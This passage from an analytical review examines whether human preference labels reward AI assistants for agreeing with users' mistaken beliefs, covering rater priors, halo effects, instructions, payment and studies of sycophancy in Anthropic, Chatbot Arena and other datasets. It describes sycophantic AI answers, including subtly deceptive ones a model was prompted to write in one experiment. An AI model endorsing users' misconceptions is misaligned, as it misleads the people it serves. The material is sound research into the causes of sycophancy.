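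These arguments defend the rater well, but a rational prior can still put errors into the labels. Suppose a rater makes 1,000 comparisons, each on a different question, and is 80 percent sure of one answer each time. This confidence is well calibrated, so 800 of the beliefs are true. The rater also checks each comparison, and the check points to the correct answer 75 percent of the time. This is the 3-to-1 evidence from the earlier example, and it is never strong enough to change the label. The table compares this rater with one who ignores belief and follows the check.

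| Rater's belief | Comparisons | Correct labels when the rater combines belief and check | Correct labels when the rater follows only the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| False | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 750 |

Using the prior gives more correct labels than following only the check, so by Hahn and Harris's standard the rater who uses it is not biased. But all 200 of that rater's errors favour a false answer that matches their own belief, compared with 50 of the 250 errors made by following only the check. Using the prior therefore makes the rater four times as likely to reward a misconception they hold.

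Whether that is acceptable depends on which comparisons a developer collects. Every mixed pair involves a user's mistaken view, so these pairs are not a random sample of questions. When the mistake is common, or when the user is also the rater, the rater's belief will be wrong far more often than one time in five, even if the rater's beliefs are reliable across all questions.

MacCoun accepts that biased interpretations can be defensible if people state the conditions behind them. A preference label gives the rater's conclusion without stating the prior behind it, so anyone who treats the label as fresh evidence about the answer is partly counting what the rater believed before reading it.

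In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, customers judge the quality of news reasonably, but firms slant their reports towards customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality. This can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. An AI developer that rewards whatever raters judge to be accurate may create a similar pressure to slant answers towards raters' beliefs. Firms in the model slant less when customers receive independent evidence about what happened, but the 80-percent rater has no such evidence.

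Agreement can still be a useful signal when raters are mostly right and their checks are weak. An experienced nurse who thinks a dose sounds too high may be unable to cite a source immediately, but the doubt is still worth recording. In the 1,000 comparisons, telling raters to ignore their prior beliefs would have produced 50 fewer correct labels. A better check would remove the need to choose between using those beliefs and ignoring them. If the check pointed to the correct answer 90 percent of the time, its evidence would be 9 to 1, enough to overturn a belief held with 80 percent confidence. Raters who combined the check with their prior beliefs would then get about 900 labels right, including 180 of the 200 where their initial belief was false.

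## Whether separate scales, instructions and payment isolate accuracy

A developer who wants raters to judge only accuracy can give accuracy its own rating scale, reword the instructions, or pay raters for being right. Most labelling projects take the weaker approach of asking raters to weigh accuracy together with other qualities.

### Accuracy in labelling instructions

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI defined a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead the user. Contractors normally had to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, but they could choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. A contractor who saw the ten-percent claim as a harmless exaggeration could have used this exception to choose the answer with the better exercises.

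Anthropic gave its crowdworkers less guidance and largely let them use their own intuitions about what counted as helpful. It selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels.

NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are much more detailed. They told annotators comparing two answers to put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Correctness included following the user's instructions as well as getting facts right, and annotators had to consider how serious the errors were, not just count them. In one example, an answer that names the right winner of the 2024 European football championship but the wrong date and city should rank above one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use AI models. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the data leaves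 out some of the subjects where misconceptions do the most harm.

OpenAI and NVIDIA both gave instructions about false premises. OpenAI's example was a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A truthful answer should reject the premise, not reply that the matter is unclear. NVIDIA told annotators to generally prefer an answer that addresses a false premise. This rule applies directly to mixed pairs, and it should help when a rater recognises the user's mistake. A rater who shares the mistake will not see a false premise, and so has no reason to apply the rule.

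Some projects try to identify judgements that raters cannot support. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA data set in which annotators could mark themselves as unsure when they could not verify key information. That option would catch a rater who doubts the ten-percent claim, but not one who feels certain of it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could consult search engines and leading AI models, under rules that depended on how objective and how controversial the question was. They discarded a pair if they could not tell which answer was better.

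### Separate scales and the halo effect

A separate accuracy scale should stop raters from giving a false answer credit for being friendly or well organised. But a rater's overall impression of an answer can influence ratings on supposedly separate criteria, which is called the halo effect. A rater who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains may like an answer that repeats this claim, and then rate it highly for clarity, fairness and accuracy without considering each one separately. Agreement bias could then affect the accuracy rating through both the rater's belief about the brain and a general liking for the answer.

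Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers on 20 political issues in a data set called PARETO. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four of the issues, read one AI answer about each, and said how far they agreed with seven statements. Five statements were about the answer: that the participant approved of it, that it was fair, that it summarised the issue well, that it included the participant's view, and that it was biased against that view. The other two were about trusting the AI and using it again.

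Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of answer | Approval from people on the conservative side | Approval from people on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Participants chose from five levels of agreement, so each step is worth 0.25. Both groups rated an answer for their own side 0.27 higher than one for the other side, which is slightly more than one step.

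Stray and colleagues found "moderate to strong" correlations between ratings on the seven statements and conclude that the statements all measure one underlying attitude. The correlations were weakest for the statement about bias, perhaps because some participants were confused that agreeing with it meant criticising the answer. The researchers also cite studies of news credibility by Meyer (1988) and by Yale and colleagues (2015). In those studies, a single factor accounted for much of the variation in people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty, so people who thought the news was fair generally thought it was accurate too.

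In PARETO, however, approval was about 8 percent lower when participants saw a balanced answer instead of one for their own side, while agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2 percent lower. The smaller drop could mean that the fairness scale removed most of the preference for one's own side. But an impartial judge would probably have rated the balanced answer as fairer, whereas people who agreed with a one-sided answer considered it at least as fair.

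PARETO covers value questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and the researchers avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Participants did not rate accuracy, so the data can't show how much belief would affect an accuracy scale. Participants also rated all the statements about an answer on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to respond consistently.

PARETO comes closest to measuring accuracy in its participants' written comments, which an AI model sorted by theme. When participants liked a one-sided answer, 26 percent of their comments praised its factual accuracy, compared with 13 percent for balanced answers they liked. The model wrote the balanced answers by condensing one-sided ones, so there is no obvious reason for the balanced answers to contain more errors. But it was told to state arguments directly as facts in the one-sided answers,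 which may have made them sound more accurate.

### Why a high correlation does not prove a halo

Ratings on separate scales can also correlate because the qualities they measure are correlated. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five scales, including helpfulness, with at least three annotators for each answer. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each of the other four scales correlated with helpfulness, and compare these correlations with those in the original HelpSteer data.

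| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so they share about 89 percent of their variation. A halo effect could explain this, but careful raters would also give the two scales similar scores, because a false answer to a factual question is usually unhelpful. The definitions also overlap, since the guidelines describe helpfulness as overall quality and combine correctness with completeness. An answer that leaves out half of what the user wanted should lose marks on both scales.

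Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for the increase from 0.853. Newer models wrote almost all their answers coherently, averaging 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. Since the answers differed less in coherence, factual accuracy may have mattered more in deciding which were helpful. Under the guidelines, correctness and helpfulness scores can also differ. When a prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no, the answer "No" gets full marks on both scales, while a complete sentence saying the same thing gets full marks for correctness but loses a point for helpfulness.

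A rough calculation suggests that shared errors also contributed. Agreement between annotators was about 0.79 on both scales, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging three annotators' scores would raise their reliability to about 0.92. If annotators' errors on the two scales were unrelated, the correlation between the scales should not be much above 0.92. It is slightly higher, so an annotator who scored an answer too generously for correctness probably tended to do the same for helpfulness. A halo would have this effect, but so would missing a false statement, which would raise both scores.

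Clearer instructions and closer supervision made annotators more consistent. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.72 during the project, before the final filtering. But part of this increase came from removing annotators who often disagreed with the others.

### Factual errors that raters miss

To detect a halo, researchers need to change one quality of an answer and see whether ratings of an unrelated quality also change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo made such a change in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), though only as an attention check. They asked crowdworkers to mark whether answers from several early chat models contained any of ten types of error. Some of the answers came from the right model but responded to a different prompt. These answers were less relevant, but no more likely than the others to be factually wrong or to contradict themselves.

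The crowdworkers reported more factual errors and contradictions in the mismatched answers, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They did not mark the answers down for repetition, formatting or refusing to help, so the halo affected only some of the criteria. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression and then assumed that the answers contained errors. Some workers may also have treated an accurate description of the wrong product as a false description of the right one.

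A separate group of crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, and the researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered that score. A refusal lowered it by 0.95 points, a formatting error by 0.76, a factual error by only 0.35, and misrepresenting information from the prompt by 0.21. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have given little weight in their overall scores to the errors that matter most for accuracy.

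Some of this difference may come from the measurements. Workers found refusals easy to identify and agreed strongly about them (0.94), but they agreed less about factual errors (0.64). If the error labels are unreliable, the estimated effect of errors on overall scores will be too small, even if the people giving those scores care about facts. Those people may also have missed the errors rather than noticed and ignored them.

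In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They instructed models to write cautiously or assertively, without showing crowdworkers these instructions, and then checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones.

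Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers had designed the experiment, so their judgements were not perfectly impartial, but the difference is large. A rater who sincerely uses a factuality scale may therefore still choose a confident false answer over a careful true one. An answer that corrects the ten-percent claim could lose marks for admitting some uncertainty about the brain.

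The researchers did not record what the crowdworkers believed, so this evidence is only about tone. It shows that factors other than accuracy can affect ratings on a separate accuracy scale, but not how much of the agreement bias such a scale removes. The models are also old, and later ones may make fewer or less obvious errors.

### Instructions to consider the opposite

Instead of adding a scale, a developer can tell raters how to think about the answers. Raters told to be fair may not know what to do differently if they already feel fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared an instruction to be fair with a more specific one in two experiments. One examined how people assess new evidence on social issues, as the 1979 death penalty experiment had, and the other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

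The researchers encouraged some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers concluded that the bias comes partly from failing to think of alternatives, and that people can correct this when someone points it out.

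Raters might be told to ask whether a brain scan would seem equally convincing if it supported the other answer. This could lead a rater who believes the ten-percent claim to examine the answer they agree with as closely as the other. It addresses unequal scrutiny, which is only one of the ways a belief can affect a label.

The double-counting formula from the previous section gives an idea of how many labels might change. With γ = 0.5, it discounts unwelcome evidence by a third for a rater who is 80 percent sure of a false answer, and by half for one who is 90 percent sure. If the instruction to consider the opposite removed this discount completely, the evidence needed to change the label would fall from 6 to 1 to 4 to 1 for the first rater, and from 18 to 1 to 9 to 1 for the second. The instruction would change a rater's label only when the evidence fell within that rater's range, so the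 health website's 3 to 1 would change neither label.

These numbers assume that raters follow the formula and that considering the opposite has no other effect. It might also prompt raters to look for extra evidence, which could change more labels, or make raters with true beliefs too willing to accept weak objections. Lord and colleagues' 1984 experiments did not involve comparing factual answers, so they leave both possibilities open.

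An instruction can also require raters to show their evidence. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators judged 1,913 individual claims from AI answers and recorded the web page and passage they used for each judgement. Two more annotators then judged 50 of the claims using the same passages, and all three sets of factuality labels matched for 94 percent of them. A recorded passage lets someone else check the judgement, which an ordinary preference label does not. But a rater who believes the ten-percent claim could still find a page that repeats it and stop there, so recording the passage doesn't guarantee a fair search.

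This kind of checking cost about $7.50 per claim. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 comparisons of two answers each, so checking one claim in every answer at that price would cost about $600,000. Many answers contain several claims, and a commercial developer may collect far more comparisons.

### Payment for accurate judgements

Paying raters for accuracy could make them more careful, and they would lose money by choosing a false answer out of kindness or loyalty. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) tested whether payment reduces bias in judgements of scientific reports. Participants read short accounts of invented studies. Some supported morally offensive claims, such as that men succeed more often than women because they have greater cognitive abilities, and others supported neutral claims, such as that eating pizza every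 day protects against flu.

In the first experiment, 101 people online rated the offensive reports lower on all five questions, by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the second, the researchers told about half of the 141 students that experts had agreed on the most accurate ratings, and promised them extra money for matching those ratings. The experts did not exist, and the researchers explained this afterwards. The table shows how much higher each group rated the neutral reports than the offensive ones, on five-point scales.

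| What students rated | Difference without the promise of payment | Difference with the promise of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report is plausible | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Research is convincing | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Research deserves funding | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Study is well conducted | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Evidence for the conclusion is good | 0.06 | −0.20 |

Colombo and colleagues found no significant effect of payment on the bias and conclude that payment may not mitigate it. This is weak evidence that payment fails. Only the plausibility ratings showed a clear bias in this experiment, so there was little for payment to correct on the other questions. On plausibility, the difference was 0.14 points smaller in the paid group. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.45 for this reduction, so payment could have removed the whole difference of 0.33 or made it somewhat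 larger.

The experiment also did not cleanly isolate the effect of moral offence. The researchers tried to choose equally believable claims, but students in an earlier test had rated one neutral claim, that a regular breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight, 3.85 out of 5 for credibility and the other claims about 2 or less. Some of the difference in plausibility may therefore reflect ordinary prior belief, which is closer to the bias that affects preference labels.

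The one clear effect of payment was to raise the ratings of both kinds of report on three of the five questions. The students may have guessed that experts would be generous. Since the reward depended on matching other people's ratings, predicting those ratings was at least as useful as examining the evidence. A developer who pays raters for agreeing with one another would create the same incentive, and when a misconception is popular, raters could earn the most by giving the false answer.

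Colombo and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's explanation of why incentives sometimes fail. Wanting to be accurate reduces bias only if people have a better way of reasoning, recognise that it is better and can use it when they choose. A rater who could look up the ten-percent claim might do so for a bonus, but a rater who can't check it can only think harder using the same beliefs.

On political questions, people may give an answer that supports their party without believing it. When payment for correct answers narrows the gap between the parties, some of the original gap probably came from insincere answers, though Kahan regards the effect of payment as unsettled. Even if payment greatly reduced answers given out of party loyalty, that would not show that it corrects sincere mistakes about the brain, where few raters have a side to support.

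Paying for accuracy also requires someone to know the correct answer. A developer can mix in some questions with known answers and pay raters according to their accuracy on those. If raters can't tell which questions these are, they have a reason to check all of them. But the bonus has to be worth the time spent checking, and raters may still be wrong on questions where the available evidence is weak.

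### How much of the bias each method removes

None of these experiments measured how much agreement bias disappears from preference labels when raters judge factual answers, so any estimate depends on why a rater chose the wrong answer. If a rater knows the facts but wants to support the user, a separate accuracy scale could remove most of the error, because the rater can express support on another scale. Payment could do the same by giving the rater a reason to choose the true answer.

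A separate scale for accuracy is less likely to help when a general impression affects every rating, as the mismatched answers showed. Asking raters to consider the opposite has the best experimental support as a remedy for unequal scrutiny, but it would change a label only when the evidence was already almost strong enough to change it.

A new scale or a request for fairness would probably remove very little agreement bias when raters firmly and sincerely hold a false belief. Paying raters or requiring them to provide evidence can help if it leads them to find new evidence strong enough to outweigh the belief.

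## What recorded preference labels show

Researchers have also looked for agreement bias in existing labels, including those Anthropic used to train its assistants. They all found at least a slight preference for some kind of agreeable answer. They disagree about how much of this preference is a fault, because an answer that agrees with the user is often correct.

### Features that predict a crowdworker's choice

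Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare each pair on 23 features, such as friendliness, relevance and truthfulness. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature adds to the chance that a crowdworker prefers an answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

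Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differ only on a feature with a weight of 0.24, the one favoured by that feature has a 56 percent chance of winning. A second feature with the same weight raises that chance to about 62 percent if it favours the same answer, and cancels out the first if it favours the other.

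The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in 1,000 held-out comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always one of the strongest predictors, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed other features, though authoritativeness was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so an answer that endorsed a user's mistake would gain from matching the user's beliefs but lose from being untrue.

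Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a correct user because the answer is true. Including truthfulness as a separate feature should keep the regression from attributing that preference to the belief feature, but this depends on how accurately GPT-4 judges truthfulness. If GPT-4 missed that an answer was more truthful, and the answer also matched the user's view, the regression could attribute the preference to the match instead.

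The belief feature also covers more than beliefs. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, an answer without meat matches that preference, and a rater would be right to choose it. The estimate of up to 6 points therefore combines agreement bias with attention to what the user wanted.

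### Who wrote the prompts in Anthropic's data

How much this result shows about self-agreement depends on who wrote the prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's own account of the project, shows that the crowdworkers wrote them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead describe the crowdworkers as choosing the more helpful answer "as if they had written the requests".

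The workers wrote the messages themselves, so the view in the prompt is also the best available clue to the rater's own view. If they had been judging replies to strangers, a preference for answers that match the user's view would be evidence only of a preference for agreement with the user, not with the rater.

It is still an imperfect clue, because a worker who constantly needs new topics may well invent a user with beliefs the worker does not share. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and it generally discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues thought that experienced workers might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

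The way Anthropic generated the replies could also hide some of the bias. About 52,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons used a system that wrote several candidates, usually 16, and picked one with a reward model trained on earlier labels. If those labels favoured agreement, both replies shown to a worker might already have agreed with the worker. Workers would then have had fewer chances to choose between agreement and correction, so the labels would understate their preference for agreement.

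### Choosing between a correction and a persuasive falsehood

The regression depends on whatever views came up in conversation, but for their test on 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues made sure the user was wrong. They took about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer incorrectly, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which one of the researchers checked. The list includes the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains.

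The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using estimates from Claude 2, an Anthropic model, of how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. Claude 2 gave 84 percent of the misconceptions less than a 5 percent chance of being true, so most of the levels separate claims with almost equally low probabilities.

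A model wrote both answers. For the agreeing answer, the researchers told it to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For the correcting answer, they asked it to explain why the belief was wrong. The agreeing answer therefore got much more help than it normally would, although a very capable sycophantic model might write one just as persuasive.

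Five crowdworkers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. They were told to choose the better answer, with no mention of accuracy, and could not check facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

This experiment tests discernment, meaning whether people can recognise a true answer when a false one is well argued. It says less about self-agreement, because the researchers did not ask the crowdworkers what they believed. Let *q* be the share of raters who already believe a misconception, *a* the chance that one of these believers chooses the false answer, and *b* the chance that anyone else does. The share of choices that go to the false answer is then

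$$qa + (1-q)b$$

The experiment measures only this total. Agreement bias would appear as a difference between *a* and *b*, but the same total can come from a large difference or from no difference. In the invented cases below, 30 percent of raters believe the misconception.

| What determines the choice | Believers who choose the false answer | Others who choose the false answer | All raters who choose it |
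|---|---|---|---|
| Only belief | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Belief and persuasive writing | 65% | 15% | 30% |
| Only persuasive writing | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The results by difficulty don't establish whether raters made mistakes because they shared the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues treat Claude 2's estimate as a rough guide to how many people believe a misconception. If so, raters made more mistakes where more of them shared the user's belief. But a claim that sounds plausible is also easier to defend, so people with no earlier opinion would probably make more mistakes on the hard items too.

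Some of the hard items are also debatable. One is the claim that we are in a sleep loss epidemic, which depends partly on what counts as an epidemic. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, so a few of the choices they counted as errors could have been reasonable.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

In the misconception test, agreeing with the user was meant to be always wrong. In ordinary conversations it is often right, so a count of how often raters prefer agreement can be a misleading measure of bias. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, and that the user is right in 900 of them. A perfectly accurate rater would choose the agreeing answer 900 times and the disagreeing one 100 times, a gap of 80 percentage points in favour of agreement without any bias. A rater who always sided with the user would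 produce a gap of 100 points. The two raters differ only on the 100 pairs in which the user is wrong.

One message can also call for both kinds of response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a tenant whose daughter developed breathing problems after the landlord ignored black mould for six months. The tenant plans to use multiple accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A good answer and a sycophantic one would both sympathise with the tenant's anger, which is reasonable, but only the good one would object to the fake reviews.

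To separate the two, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It identified the claims in each user's message and rated how well evidence supported them, with labels such as valid, contested, unsupported and invalid. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it did not challenge a claim that needed correcting.

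### Agreement in three data sets

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three data sets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers. They kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen answer with each of the others. The gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

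| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer preferred, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

These gaps include warranted agreement. The next table shows how they varied with the kind of claim.

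| Claims in the user's message | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people mostly reward agreement where it is appropriate. The Anthropic and Community Alignment columns fit this conclusion fairly well, since their gaps are largest for valid or contested claims. Chatbot Arena does not fit, because its largest gap, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement is least likely to be appropriate. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims.

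Messages in the invalid moral category did not necessarily make invalid moral claims. The researchers classified each message by its least valid claim but recorded every subject it touched on, so a message that combined a false statistic with a reasonable moral opinion could count as both invalid and moral.

Results for American annotators in Community Alignment also complicate the conclusion. Their gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, the opposite of what warranted agreement would produce. The figure for invalid claims comes from 375 pairs. Its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17 points if the pairs were independent, but the real interval is wider because each choice among four answers supplies three pairs.

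The gap also varied with the user's tone. When users who made valid claims seemed defensive or eager for validation, it was 21.8 points in Chatbot Arena and 19.3 in Anthropic's data. When they seemed open to criticism, it was 13.4 and 13.9. Chatbot Arena visitors who made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. In both data sets the user was also the rater, so a defensive tone may reflect how firmly the rater held the belief, a wish for support, or both. Either would have the same effect on the label.

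### Wrong agreement and wrong disagreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues excluded all warranted agreement by comparing how often the preferred and rejected answers agreed inappropriately. The gap fell to 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because, in 80 to 87 percent of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the rater could not reward or punish inappropriate agreement.

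Excluding those pairs shows what raters did when they had a choice. The same calculation works for the opposite fault, inappropriate pushback, in which an answer strongly challenges a correct claim.

| Data set | Pairs in which one answer agreed inappropriately | Raters who preferred that answer | Pairs in which one answer pushed back inappropriately | Raters who preferred that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
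| Anthropic | 15% | 58% | 14% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20% | 55% | 9% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 13% | 50% | 3% | 39% |

Raters in all three data sets tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user, but they did not tend to reject answers that wrongly agreed in any of them. In Anthropic's data, raters chose answers that wrongly agreed 58 percent of the time, while the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of all untied pairs. The preference for agreement in that data is therefore about as strong when warranted agreement is excluded.

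Honest raters who judge replies to their own messages by their own beliefs would produce this asymmetry, because they can tell when a reply wrongly challenges a true belief but not when it wrongly agrees with a false one. People may also simply dislike being contradicted. Answers with different faults may differ in other ways too, since a model that wrongly challenges a correct claim may write worse answers in general.

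The grader's mistakes affect these numbers too. On a test set of 299 answers, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92 percent of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader found inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. When two other AI models graded the preference data, each pair of graders gave the same verdict on only 71 to 78 percent of answers. The original grader flagged 42 percent of answers as inappropriate agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31 percent.

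If these errors are unrelated to what raters liked, they make the preference look weaker than it is. For example, if a third of the Anthropic pairs with one inappropriate agreement were grading mistakes, split evenly between preferred and rejected answers, raters would have preferred the offending answer in about 62 percent of the genuine cases, instead of 58 percent. If the grader tended to mistake polite or supportive answers for agreement, and raters liked those answers for their tone, the errors would make the preference look stronger than it is.

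The gap was smallest in Community Alignment with all three graders, at 1.5 to 3.4 points, compared with 7 to 11 points in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. This result is more secure than the order of the other two data sets, which changed with the grader. Three of the study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, so the agreement between graders is useful, although the same team ran the checks with the other graders.

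The reason Community Alignment has the smallest gap is less clear. Language does not explain it, since the gap was only 0.7 points among annotators assigned to English. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have paid more attention to values, while Chatbot Arena visitors chose whichever answer they personally liked. Community Alignment also had a larger share of examples involving users' views of themselves, about 37 percent compared with about 10 percent in Chatbot Arena and 13 percent in Anthropic's data. Because the datasets differ in several ways, comparing them cannot show which difference explains the smaller gap.

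### Warmth, hedging and accepted premises

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of sycophancy in preference data. They call it social sycophancy and define it as excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. It can occur when someone asks for advice without making a claim that could be fact-checked.

They compared preferred and rejected answers on three behaviours: validating the user's feelings or perspective, giving indirect advice instead of clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. Their sample included answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three data sets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM) and 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. UltraFeedback contains judgements by an AI model, so the advice results do not come only from human raters. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o found each behaviour.

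| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect in both samples, though the differences were only 1 to 6 percentage points. Preferred answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

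Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy, but this depends on counting warmth and indirectness as sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, points out that the validation measure responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of its experiments, the validation measure flagged both replies, and only the framing measure differed between them.

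Framing is also the closest of the three behaviours to sycophancy as the field usually defines it, since an answer that accepts a false premise does not correct the user. An answer that says the tenant's anger is understandable would count as validating even if it also rejected the fake reviews. Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people slightly prefer gentle answers, but weak evidence that they prefer answers that do not correct their mistakes.

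The lack of a difference in framing does not rule out agreement bias either, because Cheng and colleagues did not separate users whose framing was sound from users whose framing was flawed. If raters preferred answers that accepted sound framings and challenged flawed ones, the two preferences could cancel out. A bias towards accepting flawed framings could also disappear in the average if few users had a flawed framing.

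### How far the studies disagree

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of a preference in the Anthropic data, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in the same data. But their numbers are similar. If ties are split evenly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures imply that the more agreeable answer won about 55 percent of the time. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, the strongest features raised an answer's chance of being preferred to about 56 percent. Matching the user's views could be among the best of the 23 predictors and still have a small effect, because all the predictors had small effects.

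The regression accounts for qualities such as friendliness and good writing, but it does not estimate the effect of agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort the users' claims by validity but do not account for those other qualities, so raters might have chosen an answer that agrees inappropriately because it was friendlier or easier to read. Combining the two methods would give a better estimate, though it would still depend on an AI model's judgement of what is true.

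Raters in the misconception test usually chose the correction, which seems more reassuring than Anthropic's data, where raters chose the answer that agreed inappropriately slightly more often than not. This may be partly because the test raters were judging someone else's mistake. They also saw two answers that took clearly opposite positions, one of which explained the error, while the better answer in Anthropic's data may have corrected the user only briefly or asked a question instead. The answers also came from different models and covered different subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging one's own mistake.

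*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives another reason not to attribute all sycophancy to preference labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

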